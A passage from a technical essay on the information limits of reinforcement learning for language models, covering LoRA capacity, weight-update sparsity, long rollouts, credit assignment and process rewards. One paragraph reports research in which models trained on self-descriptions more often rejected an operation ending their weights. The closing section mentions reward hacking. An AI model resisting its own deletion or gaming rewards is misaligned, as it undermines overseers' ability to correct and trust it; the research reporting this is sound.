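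The bound therefore applies to knowledge of success, but a model may not need a separate entry for every problem. If it is usually right when it gives one answer a high probability, it can learn the general relation between probability and accuracy. Ten levels of confidence with a three-bit pass rate for each would take 30 bits, compared with 30,000 for the table. Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which a model converts the probability of its answer into a statement such as "I'm 80% confident". The shortcut fails where the model is confidently wrong, as when it prefers 21 here. Each unrelated error needs its own correction, and each pass rate takes many episodes to estimate. The objection still holds for a detailed map of such exceptions, but learning roughly when the model tends to be right takes far fewer bits than the limit allows.

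### Situation

Two copies of a model, one in a safety test and one serving customers, can have identical weights. The weights can't determine which copy is which, so that information has to come from elsewhere, usually as text. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model probably gets "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" from its fine-tuning data or its prompt, not from introspection. Their self-prediction training also didn't consistently improve performance on most tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The exception was a task similar to the training, in which models predict their own tokens.

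Text can convey such facts efficiently. If a model could have come from any of 1,024 equally likely developers, one sentence naming the right one supplies 10 bits, while a million verdicts on sums supply no information about the developer. Text about what a model is can also affect what it does. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on statements about what they are, with no preferences or actions in the training data. Models that learned to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject an operation that would end those weights.

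Rewards do convey one part of a model's situation, which is how the checker scores it. Carlsmith counts the reward that a model is training on among the self-locating facts, and this reward is the unknown in the Thinking Machines bound. For instance, a model can learn from its rewards, at up to one bit per episode, that a checker accepts only answers in a certain format. For most other facts about a model's situation, the objection is correct and even understated, since the reward supplies no information about them. Training could still teach a model to use situational facts that appear in its prompt or tool outputs, if doing so earned reward.

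### Self-descriptions that go out of date

Reinforcement learning changes the model, so what the model has learned about itself can become outdated. Suppose a model passes 25% of long multiplications early in training and stores that figure. If further training raises the rate to 95%, the stored figure is badly wrong. A table of 10,000 pass rates would need a revision whenever a rate moved into a new band, which pushes the total well above 30,000 bits. These revisions also depend on reward. An outdated entry that leads to unnecessary, penalized calculator use will lower the model's score, so training has some tendency to correct it. But an outdated belief about flattery can persist indefinitely if the tasks never involve flattery.

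A read-out that computes its result from the current weights avoids much of this problem. Binder and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training contained no questions about the model itself. On new prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its self-predictions partly followed the change, matching the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

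Blandfort and Pawar trained models to state their rates of behaviour and found that a tuned model partly described its behaviour before tuning. The two results are compatible if a model predicts single responses from its current internal state but recalls its rates from stored values. This is only one possible explanation, because the two experiments used different models and training.

Staleness also matters less as training goes on. Once a model's behaviour has largely settled, a description stored then stays accurate for longer, and after the final update the weights stop changing. A table written late in training could therefore still be correct when people use the model, but the information in it would have to come from the fewer episodes in that last stretch.

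## How much does reinforcement learning actually write into a model?

The one-bit bound limits what a single episode can reveal about the reward. It does not determine how much information a whole training run puts into the weights, or how much that information changes what the model does. An update's capacity is the most information it could hold, its stored information is the amount it holds after training, and its behavioural effect is how much it changes the model's outputs. These can differ enormously, and an update with very little capacity can still have a large behavioural effect.

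### A rank-1 adapter has room to spare

Much of the evidence comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-1 adapter adds the product of one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, so it has only 8,192 numbers to train. A rank-16 adapter adds sixteen such products.

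Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a policy gradient method, updating either all the weights or only adapters of various ranks. Even a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training. The team chose a Llama model because the pretraining data of Alibaba's Qwen models included material that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment with a Qwen model on harder problems gave the same result. The model learned to backtrack and check its own work with or without an adapter. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small adapters fell behind full training on large datasets, apparently because they lacked the capacity to absorb the data.

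Thinking Machines had expected this from the bound. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits. Earlier research on how many facts networks can memorise estimated a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter's 3 million parameters could store 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as many as the verdicts carried. If each problem has one right answer, the limit on the verdicts is lower still, because 32 attempts can supply at most log₂ 33 ≈ 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for the whole run.

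This result is consistent with the bound but hardly tests it, because the adapter would have done equally well whether the task required 300,000 bits or 300. To find out which is closer, researchers would have to shrink the adapter until training fails.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues did this with a method they call TinyLoRA. It uses a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to find the few strongest directions of each weight matrix W, and freezes them as U, Σ and V. The update is

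W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The P's are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. All the layers can share these numbers, so training can adjust as few as one number in the whole model.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 76% before training. Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised the score to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO.

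The run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, which produced 90,000 verdicts. The finished update consisted of thirteen 16-bit numbers, so it could hold at most 208 bits of information from those verdicts. On this task, the rewards supplied far more bits than the model needed to store.

The 15-point gain may overstate what the model learned. In a second set of experiments, which used a different training and evaluation setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised its score only to 91.8%. Much of the first gain could therefore come from adapting to the prompt or the answer format. The results on harder tests are more convincing. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196, while training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%.

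Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Differences between models fit this explanation. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments cover only mathematics.

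Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning did so much worse with the same 13 numbers because a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter. The model has to fit the wording and layout of the solution as well as the method, and a tiny update has no room for all of that. Reinforcement learning supplies fewer bits, but its rewards separate the useful features from the rest. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a weakness, because the two methods differed in their source of text as well as in their objective. The demonstrations came from outside the model, while GRPO trained on the model's own text.

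### Sums and planted secrets

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured both an adapter's capacity and how much it actually stores. To measure capacity, they trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. A model that gives a sequence probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If the trained model needs only 100 bits for one of these sequences, the adapter must have stored the other 604, because random tokens have no pattern to learn.

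LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, so Thinking Machines' figure of 2 was reasonable. Once Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of the network's output, an adapter on a network with random weights could store as much as one on a pretrained network. Pretraining therefore adds little or nothing to how much an adapter can store, although the 13-number experiments suggest that it greatly affects what an adapter can achieve.

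To compare training methods, they put an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on a small Qwen model and trained it on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The model got 77% of unseen sums right before training. Afterwards it got 93.5% to 96% with supervised fine-tuning and 94% with GRPO. Tan and colleagues then calculated

G = bits saved on the training answers − bits saved on equally many unseen answers

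A bit saved is a bit that the trained model no longer needs to encode an answer. Getting better at addition saves bits on both sets, so the difference in savings between them reflects memory of particular examples. It also reflects any chance difference in difficulty between the sets, which was estimated with adapters trained on other sums. After this correction, supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and GRPO about 57. The threefold ratio is rough because there were only three runs of each method.

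Both figures are tiny, at 0.1 and 0.03 bits per training example, and the adapter has room for more than 4 million bits. GRPO had received 48,000 verdicts. But G excludes whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, which is what improved the score on unseen sums.

The second task was to read a field from an invented staff record in the prompt. Among the ordinary questions, Tan and colleagues planted some whose answers, such as a particular user's two-digit code, were random and appeared only in the training targets. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the target itself, while GRPO uses the target only to check the model's own guesses. Both methods reached 100% on the ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning also stored 92% of the information in the two-digit random answers and 60% of the information in the eight-digit ones, but GRPO stored none.

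This is because the model hardly ever guessed the secrets. It never produced a correct eight-digit number during training. Before training, encoding one of the two-digit codes took 9.1 bits on average, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 550. GRPO sampled 1,536 answers for each of the codes that appeared most often in the training data, and between zero and ten were correct per code. The average for these codes fell only to 8.9 bits, still worse than the 6.6 bits of a blind guess among 100 codes. Even the code with ten correct guesses improved by only about half a bit.

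The sums were different because the model already solved most of them. When a sampled answer earns a reward, the update makes every digit of it more likely. Tan and colleagues write that the one-bit limit applies to answers the model doesn't produce, and that training can still store answers it produces often. This is consistent with the bound, since the model supplies the digits and the checker only indicates whether they are correct.

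### Habits and descriptions of habits

Reinforcement learning should be able to store a model's habits, because the model already produces them often. Suppose a model rechecks its long multiplications in 20% of attempts, and rechecking helps. A few thousand episodes would contain hundreds of examples, enough for GRPO to make rechecking routine. The rewards don't have to contain the method for rechecking a product, because the model's own text already does.

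But strengthening a habit doesn't teach the model that it has the habit. Training can reinforce the thought "I often slip on long multiplications" only if the model sometimes writes it, or computes something equivalent internally, and the thought helps. A model that has read about other people's arithmetic mistakes may well write such a remark now and then, but it is far less likely to write "I get 37% of seven-digit multiplications right". That statement is even harder to learn than a planted secret, because the checker rewarded a correct guess at the secret, whereas a model that wrote 34% instead of 37% would probably get the same answer to the multiplication and the same reward.

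The reward also depends on whether a self-description is useful, not on whether it is true. If a remark makes no difference to success, its positive and negative advantages cancel on average, so GRPO makes it neither more nor less likely. A false remark can become more common if it helps. For example, "I always get these wrong" may be greatly exaggerated and still earn rewards by prompting the model to check. None of these experiments measured self-descriptions, so this is an extrapolation from results on sums and secrets.

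### How many weights change?

Comparing a model's weights before and after training seems a more direct way to measure how much reinforcement learning writes into it. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared them for a range of released models and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

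These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models stored their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Rounding to bf16 erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

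Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of bf16 weights stay the same from one training step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients are non-zero. Training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where updates too small to change the bf16 weights can add up. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

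Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low precision exaggerates a real tendency. It finds that reinforcement learning changes the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions less often than chance would predict. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) summarises this explanation as a combination of small steps, the structure left by pretraining, and rounding. Training methods also differ less sharply than the first figures suggest. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares released models and finds that reinforcement learning left 47% to 86% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 2% to 60% unchanged.

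How many weights stay unchanged seems to depend most on whether the model trains on text it already finds likely. Two of Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments favor this explanation over the small number of reward bits. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own successful answers, predicting every token with no policy gradient, 91% of the weights stayed the same. They also looked at DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, one of which someone has marked as better. That mark carries at most one bit, like a verdict, yet DPO left only about 7% of weights unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

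The reward also doesn't determine the weight changes in detail. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained separately from the same starting weights, using reinforcement learning for mathematics. In nearly every layer, the two sets of changes were almost orthogonal, so the direction of one gave almost no information about the direction of the other. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% by chance. These findings are compatible because two runs can move the same weights in unrelated directions. Much of the update must therefore reflect the particular run and its data, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned from its rewards.

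The same caution applies to the rank of the weight changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes had almost the highest possible rank, but Thinking Machines got equally good results with rank-1 changes. Ordinary training evidently spreads an update over many more directions than the task requires.

### Small changes with large effects

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures how much a weight update changes a model's predictions relative to the update's size. Its measure, called leverage, is the shift the update causes in next-token probabilities on a fixed set of texts, divided by the shift from a random weight change of the same size. A leverage of 1 means the update changes the model's predictions no more than the random change does.

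| Training stage | Size of change, relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | about 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | about 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model | 0.06–0.15% | about 390–1,500 |

Reinforcement learning moves the weights very little, but in directions that strongly affect predictions. Its total effect still appears smaller than that of supervised fine-tuning. For small updates, the shift in predictions grows with leverage times the square of the update's size. That product is about 700 × 0.001² = 0.0007 for a typical reinforcement learning run and about 5.5 × 0.155² ≈ 0.13 for supervised fine-tuning, nearly 200 times as much. This comparison is rough because the formula becomes less accurate for large updates and the stages started from different weights. Distance also explains some of the gap in leverage. In Shiromani's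 controlled experiments, supervised fine-tuning lost leverage as it moved further from its starting point, and at equal distances DPO's leverage was only two to four times higher.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate while shifting its predictions only slightly on average. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. One version's next-token predictions were almost identical to the original model's at more than 83% of positions in its answers, and the other's were at more than 98%.

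The team then had the original model answer problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, but used the more lightly changed version's token wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which was that version's own score. When the team instead put about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the lightly changed version's answers, accuracy fell back to 8%. With the more heavily changed version, raising the original model's accuracy from 8% to 44% took about 280 tokens per answer.

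Most of these tokens were ones that the original model already favoured. Even where the predictions differed sharply, the original model's top three choices included more than 80% of one trained version's first choices and more than 90% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had mostly reordered existing options. But it still had to teach the model when to reorder them, in a way that carried over to new problems, so a count of replaced tokens doesn't measure how much information training wrote into the model.

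### Few bits, well aimed

Reward bits are few but well targeted, which helps explain these results. In pretraining, every token supplies information, but nearly all of it is irrelevant to any one task. Training corrects a model for mispredicting an author's choice of synonym in the same way as for mispredicting the result of a sum. According to this explanation, the signal for a particular skill is so relatively weak late in pretraining that the weights mostly drift. An outcome reward depends only on success at the task, so a few bits can improve the model quickly, sometimes within ten training steps.

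A similar effect occurs within pretraining. When developers sharply lower the learning rate near the end, the noise in the updates shrinks and the model's predictions improve within hundreds or thousands of steps. That improvement is spread over everything in the training text, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates its gains on the rewarded task. Shiromani's leverage of about 1 for late pretraining supports the claim about wandering. But on mathematics and code, some stretches of pretraining had a leverage of up to 25, so the movement there was not all noise.

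The reward from a single episode is still noisy because it applies equally to every token of the attempt, including tokens that didn't affect the outcome. Training therefore relies on many episodes, as well as on the objective, to credit the right tokens.

If this explanation is right, so is part of the objection, since a few well-targeted bits can't teach a model something far from what it already does. A tiny change in the weights can transform behaviour only because pretraining has already built most of what the new behaviour needs. The same should hold for self-assessment. If a model never judges its own work accurately, it will probably need examples of accurate judgement before a reward can make such judgement more common.

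## Do longer rollouts weaken the signal or enrich it?

The one-bit limit doesn't depend on episode length, so a longer episode spreads the same bit over more text. In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimated how little information that leaves per token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, naming one token takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and late in pretraining a model predicts text so well that the next token supplies only about 3 bits.

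Ord based the estimate for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, two versions of which used about 12,000 and 23,000 tokens per AIME problem. One right-or-wrong verdict per 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. Ord had to guess the number of tokens for agents, which work through a task over many turns with tools. The evaluation group METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including tokens it read, and Ord took 1 million written tokens as a reasonable figure. That gives a millionth of a bit per token, about 3 million times less than pretraining.

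Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, assuming 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens. If each weight can hold about 30 bits, there are 3 bits of storage per token. This assumption favors pretraining, because Thinking Machines used a capacity estimate of only 2 bits per weight, which would leave room for 0.2 bits per token. The gap would then shrink, but it would still be between 2,000 and 200,000 times.

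Most published training episodes from 2026 are shorter than Ord's million tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives context limits of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens for reinforcement learning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention research agents whose episodes exceed 256,000 tokens. *ThunderSync* (2026), on faster training for agents, allows 300 turns and 131,072 tokens of context, but the model may write only 16,384 of those tokens. At least seven-eighths of a full context is therefore text that the model only reads, and the reward provides at most one bit for up to 16,384 written tokens. Evaluations can be much longer than these training episodes. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai (2026) reports an average of 31 million tokens per attempt at large software projects, and a maximum of 877 million. Ord notes that the major labs don't usually publish their training lengths,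 so their training episodes may be closer in length to these evaluations.

Ord also cautions against reading too much into the ratio. Both figures are upper limits, reward bits are more relevant to the task than most bits of web text, and partial credit can raise the limit. A 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. *K2-Horizon* already uses graded scores for office work and tool use.

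Ord's prediction that reinforcement learning will add depth but little breadth draws on DeepMind's Atari agents. They became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Unlike language models, those agents had no pretraining, so the comparison is imperfect. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on command-line tasks, and its score on code-editing tasks, which it had never trained on, rose from 1.4% to 9.7%. However, a model's knowledge of its own habits may be less closely related to command-line work than code editing is.

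### Why long tasks reward noticing mistakes

Besides the outcome reward, a long episode contains the model's mistakes, the error messages they caused and its attempts to fix them. Dwarkesh Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that pretraining text may explain how to do a task but lacks the reasoning that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates that reasoning itself.

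Such corrections are also more valuable in longer rollouts. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of making a mistake that will fail the task unless repaired, and can learn to notice and repair half of these mistakes. This would raise its pass rate from 98% to 99% on a one-step task, and from 13% to 37% on a 100-step task.

An agent doesn't always need self-knowledge to notice a mistake. When a command fails, the terminal prints an error, and the right response is the same whoever typed the command. Self-knowledge helps more when mistakes produce no error message and the agent can check only a few steps. Suppose ten of the 100 steps are long multiplications with an 11% risk of a mistake each, the other 90 have a 1% risk, and the agent can check ten steps and fix any mistakes it finds. Without checks, the pass rate is again 13%. Checking ten steps at random raises it to about 16%,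 while checking the ten multiplications raises it to 40%. This is a much stronger incentive than a short task could provide. But the agent would do equally well if it believed that everyone slips on long multiplications, so the incentive favours self-knowledge in particular only where the model's weaknesses are unusual.

### Reading an error message is not learning to predict it

Suppose an agent runs a script, gets an error saying that the package numpy is missing, and installs it. A policy gradient scores only the text the model wrote, so *K2-Horizon* masks all tool outputs and simulated user replies from the update. The model can still learn what to do after such an error, because the error is in its context when it writes the install command. But the update doesn't train it to predict the error, so it doesn't directly learn which of its commands will fail.

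In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on command-line tasks with GRPO, then tested how well the models had learned to predict terminal output, using 2,168 episodes generated by a larger model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the pass rate on held-out tasks from 34% to 55% but barely changed the prediction error. A model can evidently get much better at completing tasks without getting much better at predicting the results of its actions.

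Their method, ECHO, adds a second term to the update that trains the model to predict the terminal's replies to its own commands. With it, the prediction error on held-out tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token and the pass rate reached 64%. In natural-log units, the standard for this measure, 0.29 is about 0.4 bits. Ten thousand tokens of terminal output would then supply about 4,000 bits, although some would be unpredictable noise. ECHO gets these bits from failed episodes too. When Shrivastava and colleagues switched off the reward and trained an ECHO model on prediction alone, its pass rate rose by up to 10 points on new Python tasks. It fell by about 4 points on a set of broader command-line tasks, which the model had solved about as often beforehand. They suspect that the terminal's output in those tasks gives less information about what to do next. When they set the weight of the prediction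 term too high, some runs collapsed into episodes whose outputs were easy to predict and useless.

Supervised fine-tuning on agents' episodes usually leaves out the observations too. Zhang and colleagues found that training only on the agent's actions made a model worse at predicting terminal output. Training on observations as well prevented this and mostly led to better results after reinforcement learning. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, it slightly lowered the pass rate on a single attempt, from 12.3% to 11.0%, but raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

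Other groups are more selective about prediction targets. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later responses to decide which observations are worth predicting, and *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) favours observations that follow less certain actions. *EnvRL* (2026) also trains the agent to infer which action caused a change in its surroundings.

If a model has just written a program and must predict the results of twenty tests, it has to estimate whether its own code works, and the results can supply up to 20 bits. But this may not require self-knowledge, because the model could make the same estimate by reading the code as if someone else had written it. The improvement in predictions from ECHO carried over to another model's episodes, so at least part of what the model learned was about terminals in general. To isolate the self-knowledge, researchers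 could test whether a model predicts the results of its own code better than an equally capable model predicts them.

### One verdict for a hundred decisions

An outcome reward alone doesn't identify which parts of a long episode deserve the credit. Suppose an agent makes 100 yes-or-no decisions in each episode, all by coin toss. Rerunning the tests before submitting raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, and the other 99 decisions make no difference. After a success, the update makes all 100 choices more likely because they share one advantage. Only averaging over many episodes can separate the useful choice from the rest.

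We can keep a running score for "yes" on each decision, adding the episode's advantage when the agent chose yes and subtracting it when the agent chose no. The score for rerunning the tests, the one useful decision, rises by 0.05 per episode on average. Every score also swings at random by about 0.5 per episode, but these swings accumulate only with the square root of the number of episodes. After 100 episodes, the useful decision has gained about 5 points, and a typical useless decision has moved about as far by chance. After 1,600 episodes, the useful decision has gained about 80 points, and a typical useless one has moved about 20. The 99 useless decisions together still move the weights more than the useful one does until about 10,000 episodes, or about 100,000 if each episode has 1,000 decisions.

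*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that outcome-only supervision becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. Scoring individual steps could help. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that researchers have tested credit-assignment methods mostly on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, and predicts that estimates for single turns will become unreliable in much longer episodes.

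Recovering from a mistake is especially hard to credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GRPO compares every step with the average reward from the start of the task, even after the agent's chance of success has changed. Suppose that average is 50%, and an early mistake cuts the chance of success to 30% if the agent notices it and 10% if it doesn't. The average advantage is then −0.2 for noticing and −0.4 for not noticing. Training discourages both responses, but it discourages not noticing twice as strongly, so over many episodes the model still learns to notice. However, 70% of the episodes in which it notices still end in failure, and each of those penalizes it for noticing.

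### When reward teaches a network to keep track

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) provides the closest controlled test of whether an outcome reward can teach a network to track something it never sees directly. Each task is a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, a coin toss decides whether the agent or chance picks the next symbol. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and gets a reward of 1 only if the final count is even. An agent that tracks the state can win 75% of the time by choosing correctly whenever it controls the last symbol, compared with 50% for random play.

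Allchin trained small recurrent networks on such tasks, then tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could read the true state from their internal activity. The same networks tracked the state perfectly when trained on the right answers, so any failure would come from the learning method rather than a lack of capacity. With a basic policy gradient method, the networks still played the parity task at random level after 960,000 episodes, and the probe did no better than chance. PPO, a stronger method, did better, but the probe still found less than half of what it could have.

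A shortage of bits can't explain this failure. Six bits are enough to specify the parity machine: four for where each symbol leads from each state, and two for which states win. An ideal observer who saw the symbols and the outcomes could identify the machine within a few dozen episodes. The network had nearly a million outcomes, each with near-even odds of a win or a loss, and learned nothing that the probe could detect.

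Allchin proposes credit assignment as a possible explanation. Suppose the agent picks the third of ten symbols. If chance picks even one of the seven that follow, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent picked. Its choice affects the expected reward only if it controls all seven, which happens once in 128 episodes. Allchin proves that credit for early choices shrinks exponentially in this way on a class of such machines, provided that the agent's later choices don't yet respond to what it sees. An agent that has begun to respond can overcome this difficulty, so the proof applies to the start of learning and doesn't rule out learning altogether.

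The pattern held for networks trained with PPO on 153 new, randomly generated automata. In 103 of these automata, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, so no input erases the difference between two states. The networks failed to track the state in 86 of those 103, compared with 20 of the other 50. Networks that failed to track the state usually played badly, with only 2 of the 106 earning at least 85% of the best possible reward.

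More informative observations helped a great deal. Allchin added an extra symbol at every step of a machine that tracks the remainder of a binary number after division by five. When the symbol was pure noise, the probe beat its baseline by 14 percentage points. When it revealed the true state 10% of the time, the margin rose to 38 points, and to 47 when the network also had to predict the symbol. Most of the gain therefore came from the informative symbol under ordinary reward training, which supports the idea that rich rollouts help even without a prediction term.

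Tracking an automaton resembles one kind of self-modelling, in which an agent counts its failed attempts or tracks how far it has strayed from its plan. Both require computing a hidden quantity from the history because the reward depends on it. A disposition, by contrast, stays the same from step to step, is already determined by the weights, and may never show in the symbols of one episode. The study's networks were also tiny and had no pretraining. In a small follow-up, Allchin could already read part of the state from the activity of Qwen models before reinforcement learning began. The study is therefore better evidence about how outcome rewards can fail than about how often they fail in large models.

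### Self-models that last for one episode

An agent that has got three of its first four multiplications wrong can see this in its transcript, conclude that it is unreliable at multiplication, and use a calculator for the rest of the task. For that episode, it has an accurate self-model that came from the context and required no bits from the reward. Reinforcement learning only has to make the general habit of looking back at recent mistakes and adjusting more common. That habit may take very few bits to select, and it works for weaknesses that nobody anticipated. The self-model also stays up to date as training changes the agent, because each episode supplies fresh evidence.

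Some training methods reward the model's record of its own work directly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that summarises its progress when its context fills up, then continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model writes, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that help the model finish the task. A note such as "my last two fixes broke the login page" can earn reward.

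The level of detail in such notes depends on what success requires. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained one network to describe a rule to another in eight invented symbols. The rules came from 239 families. A decoder could identify the right family from the message about 9% of the time when the first network learned only from the second network's success, and 42% of the time when it received a detailed error signal. The messages learned from success alone grouped many rules under a few labels. Cursor's model already has a language for describing its work, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that outcome rewards favour useful categories over a full account.

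The agent loses its transcript when the episode ends. The update may have strengthened the habit of counting mistakes, but it has no term for storing the count. If a user opens a new conversation and asks how often the model gets long multiplications wrong, the model has no earlier attempts in its context and has to answer from its weights. It could therefore be well calibrated about its error rate an hour into a task but badly wrong about it in the first reply of a new conversation.

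## Do process rewards and token-level teachers remove the limit?

The one-bit limit applies to a single pass-or-fail score per episode. Scoring every step or token raises the limit, in principle by a factor of up to the number of scores.

### The bound for many scores

Suppose an episode has T steps, and a scorer gives each step t a score r_t with B_t possible values. R now stands for the whole rule by which the scorer marks steps. The weight update G depends on the scores and on S, the set of directions that make each step more likely. If the scores arrive only after the episode ends, S again contains no information about R, and the data-processing inequality gives

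I(G; R | history) ≤ I(r₁, …, r_T; R | S, history) ≤ H(r₁, …, r_T)

Knowing the earlier scores can only reduce the average uncertainty about the later ones, so the entropy of the whole list is at most the sum of the separate entropies:

H(r₁, …, r_T) ≤ H(r₁) + … + H(r_T) ≤ log₂ B₁ + … + log₂ B_T

Twenty right-or-wrong marks can therefore carry up to 20 bits. A quiz of twenty yes-or-no questions with a random answer key reaches this limit. A single mark for whether all twenty answers are right would carry only about 0.00002 bits, because a guesser passes about once in a million attempts.

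Steps in a solution are rarely independent like this. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes human annotators who find the first serious error, mark every step before it correct and mark the rest incorrect. Twenty steps can then be marked in only 21 ways, because the first error is at one of the twenty steps or there is none. That lowers the limit from 20 bits to log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong when all earlier steps are right, the twenty marks provide 3.7 bits on average, about four times the 0.94 bits from a single verdict that passes the solution only if every step is right.

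### Scoring the steps

A process reward model is a network trained to predict step scores, so people don't have to mark each new solution. In an early test, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained on step labels with models trained on outcomes. Each model chose from 500 solutions to a problem, and the one trained on step labels chose better at every amount of training data. This tested choosing between finished solutions, which is easier than providing a reward that another model is trained to maximise.

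Human labels are expensive. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking on difficult mathematics, annotation took more than 500 hours. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) avoids human labels by having a model, called the completer, finish the solution several times from each step. The score of a step is then

c_t = correct completions from step t / all completions from step t

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error with fewer sampled completions. If any completion from the midpoint reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half of the solution. Otherwise, it moves to the first half.

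These scores still come from checking final answers. Eight completions from each of twenty steps require 160 more attempts, and the only new information about the answer key comes from those checks. The scores also depend on the completer. *Athena* (2025) points out that a strong completer can recover from a wrong step, while a weak one can fail after a correct step. Keeping only the labels on which the two agreed raised accuracy to 94%, from 83% for the strong completer alone and 78% for the weak one.

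DeepSeek abandoned process reward models early in its work on R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs that project's history, lists the reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned scorer can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task, and developers have to keep retraining the scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports reward hacking with a learned reward for helpfulness.

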